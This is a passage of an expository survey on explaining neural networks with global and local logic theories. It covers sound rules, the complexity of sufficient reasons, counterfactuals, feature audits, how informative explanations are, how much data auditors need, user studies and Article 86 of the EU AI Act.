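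In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024), Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues trained a popular architecture, which allows negative weights, on standard tasks of completing missing facts. The networks were often highly accurate, yet the researchers verified that no Datalog rule was sound for them. Changing the training to favour sound rules produced some but reduced accuracy.

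The networks can still behave predictably even when they have no sound rules. In the payment example, if no customer in practice has more than ten payees, the rule for `suspicious` has perfect fidelity. It is unsound only because a sound rule must hold on every possible dataset, including those with customers who pay dozens of people.

### Whether local or global reasons are harder to compute

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares local and global explanations by how hard they are to compute in the worst case. Its local explanation is a sufficient reason for one query, and its global explanation is a set of features sufficient for every query, so the output never depends on features outside the set.

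The table uses standard classes of difficulty. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. For NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, nobody knows such an algorithm. In the first case a solution is easy to check, and in the second a counterexample is. The classes Σ₂ and Π₂ are believed to be harder still. Each cell gives the local result, then the global one:

| Task | Linear models | Decision trees | Neural networks |
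|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a set of features is sufficient | P / coNP-complete | P / P | coNP-complete / coNP-complete |
| Find the size of the smallest sufficient set | P / coNP-complete | NP-complete / P | Σ₂-complete / coNP-complete |
| Check that a feature is in no minimal sufficient set | coNP-complete / coNP-complete | coNP-complete / P | Π₂-complete / coNP-complete |
| Check that a feature is in every sufficient set | P / P | P / P | P / coNP-complete |

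For linear models, the local task is easy because each feature's effect can be measured separately. The four-input network is linear up to its threshold. On the query 1110 the sum is 7, and it can fall by up to 4 without changing the output. Letting a vary could lower the sum by 3, and letting b, c or d vary could lower it by 2 each. Dropping the conditions with the smallest effects first removes two of the conditions on b, c and d, which leaves a smallest reason such as `a, b`.

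Globally, whether a feature ever matters depends on how all the other weights combine. Suppose a unit has weights 2, 4, 6 and 1. With a threshold of 5, the last input matters because the others can add up to exactly 4. With a threshold of 6, it never matters because the others can only add up to even numbers. With many large weights, deciding whether an input matters becomes the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

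For trees and networks, finding a smallest set is harder locally because there can be many candidates. For example, if all 20 inputs are 1 in the unit with 20 equal links that switches on when at least ten are active, any ten inputs form a minimal sufficient reason, which gives 184,756 for this one query. Bassan and colleagues prove that there is always exactly one minimal global set. It contains every feature that can change the output on some input, so a deletion algorithm finds it regardless of the order in which it tests the features.

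These results do not show that a readable global theory of a network is easier to find than a local one. The global set for the four-input network, {a, b, c, d}, shows only that all four inputs matter. A global theory also needs rules that show how the inputs combine.

The complexity classes also describe worst cases, which may not arise with small models. Ignatiev and colleagues computed smallest sufficient reasons for their boosted trees in about a minute on average for the hardest dataset and less than two seconds for the others. The deletion algorithm skips the hardest task, finding a smallest reason, and returns a reason that no single deletion can shorten.

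The hardness results in the table are proved by reductions between problems. They rule out polynomial-time algorithms only if P and NP differ, which is still an open question.

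## Which questions a global or a local theory can answer

A theory distilled from a neural network may answer one question about the network well and another badly. When a bank uses a network to decide on loans, a refused applicant wants to know why the network rejected the application and what would change the result. The bank wants to predict the network's outputs on next year's applicants, a regulator wants to know whether the network uses a forbidden feature, and an engineer may want to know how the network computes its outputs.

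### Why the network gave this output

The four-input network outputs 1 when 3a + 2b + 2c − 2d ≥ 3. On the query 1110, all four rules of its exact global theory apply, so the output has four sufficient reasons: `a, not d`; `a, b`; `a, c`; and `b, c, not d`. A local method usually returns only one of these. If it returns `a, b`, a reader may wrongly conclude that b was necessary. Listing every sufficient reason avoids this mistake, but one query can have thousands.

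A shorter global theory can give a reason for an output the network did not produce. On input 1001, the rule `out :- a.` gives `a` as the reason for an output of 1, but the network outputs 0.

Local theories mislead readers who apply the reason for one query to another. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) scores a set of features by its local relevance, the probability that a random input gets the query's output given that it agrees with the query on those features. If all sixteen inputs are equally likely, the local relevance of a is 7/8 for 1110 and 1/8 for 1001. In the paper's loan example, income nearly determines one applicant's outcome but may be a poor guide to the model's output for others, because features interact.

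### What would change the output

Although b appears in the sufficient reason `a, b`, switching it off on 1110 leaves the output at 1. No single flip changes this output. Each sufficient reason is enough to keep the output in place, so a change has to break all of them. There are four smallest ways to do that:

- switch off a and b
- switch off a and c
- switch off a and switch on d
- switch off b and c and switch on d

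All four output 0. So the full set of sufficient reasons for a query answers the question exactly, as does an exact global theory. An incomplete set can mislead. Someone who knows only `a, b` and `a, c` would expect switching off `a` to be enough, but the network still outputs 1 on 0110. The global theory `out :- a.` leads to the same mistake. Fitted local theories are also unreliable here, as LORE's counterfactual rules showed.

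Even a correct answer is about the network's inputs, which people cannot always change one at a time. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts assessed explanations of credit decisions under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. One expert suspected that a global plot was misleading, because moving money from savings to a checking account would not really improve the chance of credit.

### What the network will do on new inputs

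This question suits a global theory, because the theory's fidelity on a fresh sample estimates how often its predictions will be right. The estimate no longer holds if the distribution of inputs changes, and it can be high even if the theory is always wrong for a small group.

A local theory may predict well only near its query, as `out :- b, c, not d.` does. Sound rules can safely predict the output for any input they cover, but give no prediction for other inputs. Unproved rules may do poorly on new cases, as LORE's did on the reoffending data.

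### Whether the network uses a forbidden feature

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calls a model sensitive to a feature if changing that feature alone changes the output for some input. The original and changed inputs form a responsive pair. In the four-input network, two of the eight pairs that differ only in d are responsive: 1000 with 1001, and 0110 with 0111. An auditor who can query the network can look for such pairs without a theory. If one pair in 1,000 is responsive, testing about 3,000 random pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

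A global theory that omits a feature can put an upper bound on how much that feature matters. The theory gives both inputs in a pair the same output, so it is wrong on at least one input in every responsive pair. If the two inputs in each pair are equally likely and the theory has 99% fidelity, at most 2% of inputs belong to responsive pairs. For d, the responsive pairs contain four of the sixteen inputs, so any theory without d is wrong at least 12.5% of the time, which is the error rate of `out :- a.` The bound does not hold when the omitted feature always varies together with a permitted one, because the theory can then use the permitted feature instead.

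A sufficient reason that contains d proves that the network uses d. If the condition on d is dropped, some input z satisfies the remaining conditions but has a different output. Changing d in z to its value in the query restores the output, so z and the changed input form a responsive pair. For `b, c, not d`, the pair is 0111 and 0110. An anchor that contains d does not prove that the network uses d, since anchors can include irrelevant conditions. A sufficient reason without d shows only that changing d would not affect the output for that query. If an auditor collects explanations only for people with a = 1 and b = 1, every explanation could be `a, b`, and d would never appear.

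How much an explanation reveals also depends on what the auditor already knows. Yadav and colleagues show that if the model is linear, a single counterfactual is enough, as long as it is the nearest input with a different output. The difference between the query and that input is parallel to the weight vector, so any feature that stays the same has a weight of zero. In the worst case, anchors may add no information beyond the model's outputs, even with perfect precision, but typical anchors reduced the number of queries in the paper's experiments. All these results assume that the model's owner answers truthfully.

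### How the network computes

Yadav and colleagues call a property testable if it is the same for any two models that give the same outputs on every input. Sensitivity to a feature is testable, but how a network computes its outputs is not, because the original four-input network and the one built from its four rules compute the same outputs in different ways.

No theory fitted to outputs alone, global or local, can therefore settle this question, and adding more local theories does not help. The network has no hidden units, yet the exact global theory might suggest that it checks four separate conditions, and the local rule `b, c, not d` might suggest that it has a unit that detects this combination. Finding a network's mechanism requires experiments on its internal units.

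### When an explanation is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, make the recipient's prior knowledge part of their definition. Let F be the class of functions that the recipient considers possible. Learning the output on the query x₀ leaves F_predict, the functions in F with that output on x₀. The explanation leaves F_explain, the functions in F_predict for which the same explanation would also be correct. The explanation is informative if

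R_n(F_explain) < R_n(F_predict).

R_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random labels:

R_n(F) = E[ sup (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ].

The supremum runs over every g in F, the n inputs xᵢ are random, and each label σᵢ is 1 or −1 with equal probability.

For example, there are 65,536 functions from four binary inputs to one binary output. Knowing only that the output on 1110 is 1 leaves 32,768 of them. A proof that `out :- a, b.` is sound fixes three more outputs and leaves 4,096. None of these 4,096 functions can match a sample in which 1100 has the label 0, so the complexity of the remaining set is lower and the explanation is informative. An explanation that only repeats the output is perfectly faithful, but it rules out none of the 32,768.

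With continuous inputs, Günther and colleagues prove that several popular explanations are uninformative unless the recipient knows that the function is simple:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the function could be | Informative if the function is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the query | any differentiable function | one whose gradient is bounded and changes at a bounded rate |
| SHAP values | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
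| Anchor with precision below 100% | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Any input with a different output | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |

The proofs show that a sufficiently flexible function can satisfy the explanation and still match any labels on a finite sample. For gradients, one changes the function only in a tiny neighbourhood of the query that contains no sampled inputs. For an anchor with 95% precision, one builds a deep tree with a tiny leaf around each sampled input, then sets the tree's other outputs to bring the precision to 95%. According to Günther and colleagues, collecting more explanations doesn't help if each is uninformative. For gradients, this is because one can make the same small change around every query.

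Some explanations are informative even for very flexible functions because they guarantee something about a whole region. An anchor with 100% precision is informative in this way if its region has positive probability. The nearest counterfactual is too, because it guarantees that no closer input has a different output. Gradients become informative for functions with bounded gradients if they come with a guarantee that the gradient changes slowly within a stated radius. The result for anchors implies that a sound rule is informative for any network, as long as the rule covers a region with positive probability. The argument about anchors with 95% precision also applies to local theories from LORE or ILASP whose fidelity is below 100%.

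An explanation that is uninformative in this sense can still be useful. If an anchor has 95% precision, someone who draws a new input from its region can predict the output with a 5% chance of error. The definition does not capture this because it depends on which functions remain possible, not on how often predictions are right. It also classes an explanation as informative if it reduces complexity at all, however slightly. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that the definition does not measure the amount of information, and that even functions with bounded curvature can be complex enough to classify images accurately.

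### How much data an outside auditor needs

An informative explanation may still be false. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor who cannot choose inputs and sees only n random cases, each with its output and explanation. An explanation consists of a region around the query and a simple classifier for that region. The auditor wants to estimate the share of explanations that are wrong on more than a fraction γ of their region. The auditor can test an explanation only on other cases that fall in its region, and a region with probability λ contains nλ of the cases on average.

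Let λ be the probability of the smallest region. For any auditor, there is a network and a set of explanations for which the estimate is inaccurate at least a third of the time if

n ≤ c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε)).

Here ε is the larger of two error tolerances, ε₁ for the threshold γ and ε₂ for the estimated share, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, the necessary number of cases is therefore roughly proportional to 1/λ. A second theorem gives a simple auditor that always succeeds with high probability, using about

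1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

The proof of the second theorem includes the constants. Suppose the auditor wants an estimate within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Explanations with an error above 15% must count as bad and those below 5% as good, while those in between may count as either. The guaranteed number of cases is then:

| Probability of the smallest region | Cases that suffice |
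|---|---|
| 10% | 540,000 |
| 1% | 4.2 million |
| 0.1% | 41 million |

These are worst-case guarantees, and real audits may need far fewer cases. But regions can be much smaller than 0.1%. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, where the network gives one output on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. If a linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere has a ball as its region, either the explanation is wrong on at least a sixth of the region or the region has a probability of at most 3^(1−d). In a larger ball, the spheres curve too much for a flat boundary to separate them. In 30 dimensions, eight billion random cases would have only about a 0.01% chance of including one in such a small region.

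The problem is less severe for rules for tabular data with few features, where anchors often cover a substantial share of the data. A global theory doesn't have this problem, because it can be tested on any case. A thousand random cases are enough to estimate its fidelity to within about three percentage points.

An auditor who can query the network on chosen inputs can also avoid the problem by sampling directly from an explanation's region, however small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise conclude that outside auditors need more access to the model, and they add that passing such an audit is necessary but not sufficient for trust.

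### Whether explanations help people

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had 32 undergraduates predict a network's outputs before and after seeing explanations of other examples. On income data, average accuracy was about 71% beforehand. LIME raised it by 11 percentage points and anchor rules by 5, but only LIME's gain was statistically significant. The confidence interval for anchors runs from about −4 to +14 points, so the experiment does not show that rules are useless or worse than LIME. On film reviews, neither method made a clear difference. Students' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them.

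*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to comparing global with local theories. The study gave 173 people hotel reviews that a model had classified as genuine or fake. Participants guessed the model's output, then tried to change that output by editing the review without altering what it conveyed about the hotel. During training they saw explanations and could see how each edit affected the output, but in the test they had no explanations.

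One of the models was BERT, a neural language model. Its global theory was a linear model that Arora and colleagues fitted to BERT's outputs on 13,700 other reviews. The linear model matched those outputs 88.2% of the time. Participants saw the linear model's word weights as highlights in the text, and one group also saw the 20 words that counted most towards each class. Integrated gradients, in the third row, is another local method that scores words.

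| Explanation of BERT in training | Outputs guessed correctly | Outputs changed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Global linear model | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| Global linear model with word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% |

None of the explanations clearly improved the guesses, but the global model with word lists clearly helped people change BERT's outputs. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations and exploit them without understanding how everything combines. That is enough to find some of a model's weaknesses. The word lists themselves may explain much of the gain, since a list is probably easier to remember than highlights in separate reviews. The group that saw the global model's highlights without the lists changed fewer outputs. A list of words that recur in local explanations might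 have helped as well.

In *Best of both worlds* (2021), 78 people predicted whether an image classifier would answer "zebra". Those given both global and local explanations reached 82% accuracy, significantly better than those given only global ones. But the group given both saw a local explanation of each test image, which may have revealed part of the answer. For this reason, Hase and Bansal tested people on different examples from the ones they explained.

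*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments with 1,150 participants in which uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions.

For other tasks, the evidence is mixed. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes a study in which local explanations were better than global ones for judging a model's fairness, because they showed which unfair features affected a particular prediction. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), some studies found that global explanations improved understanding and reduced excessive trust, while others found that they only added work. Global explanations tended to help when people could not easily check the answer, as in predicting reoffending, but not when reading a text was enough. None of these experiments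 gave people a global logic program, so they did not test its value to readers.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

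This right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, but an amendment has complicated its status. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply to the high-risk systems in question only from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

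Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the AI Act Service Desk marks no amendment to it, so the right appears to have applied since August. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so it is uncertain whether anyone can use the right effectively before December 2027. According to an AlgoSoc opinion piece, its practical impact is also likely to be limited, because the GDPR already contains a similar right and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems.

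The article does not prescribe a method, but a global theory alone seems a poor fit. Participants in *The explanation dialogues* objected that global explanations did not refer to the customer's own case and were unsuitable for exercising individual rights. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants explanations that let people challenge a decision effectively. A sound local rule would be more useful for that than a fitted one, because the applicant could rely on it in an argument. Günther and colleagues doubt that current local methods are suitable for high-risk uses, and mention the AI Act in particular. Even a perfect theory of the network would cover only part of what the article requires, since the organisation that made the decision must also explain what role the network's output played in its procedure.

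### Readable models instead of explanations

Some researchers would avoid these difficulties by using a readable model from the start, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 for high-stakes decisions. In Hase and Bansal's summary of her distinction, a model is interpretable if people can directly understand its computations, whereas explanations added afterwards only approximate those computations and may mislead.

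The argument is strong when a readable model is accurate enough. Its rules make the decisions, so their fidelity is 100% by definition, and nobody can substitute a surrogate that makes the model look better than it is. The loss in accuracy can be small. On the hotel reviews, a linear model trained on the true labels was right 87.8% of the time, and BERT 89.8%. The rules that MofN extracted for splice junctions were more accurate than the network.

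But people don't always understand a model with a simple form. In a study by Arora and colleagues, participants guessed that linear model's outputs correctly 54.5% of the time when they saw its word weights and 53.1% of the time when they didn't. Arora and colleagues also cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people could predict the outputs of a linear model with two features but not those of one with eight. A logic program with thousands of rules would be no easier to predict.

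Replacing a network with a logic theory can also reduce accuracy far more than it did on the hotel reviews. On letter recognition, the best of Suh and Jha's logic models was more than 20 percentage points less accurate than the network. For images, the predicates in a readable theory may depend on a network, so replacing the last layers leaves much of the black box in place. A new model also doesn't explain past decisions. An applicant whom a bank's network refused last month needs an explanation of that network, even if the bank has since replaced it.

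An organisation can use a surrogate to help decide whether to replace its network. It can fit a small theory to the network's outputs, then compare the accuracy of the two on the true labels. If the theory is accurate enough, the organisation can use it to make the decisions. If not, the cases that only the network gets right are those where replacing it would introduce errors.
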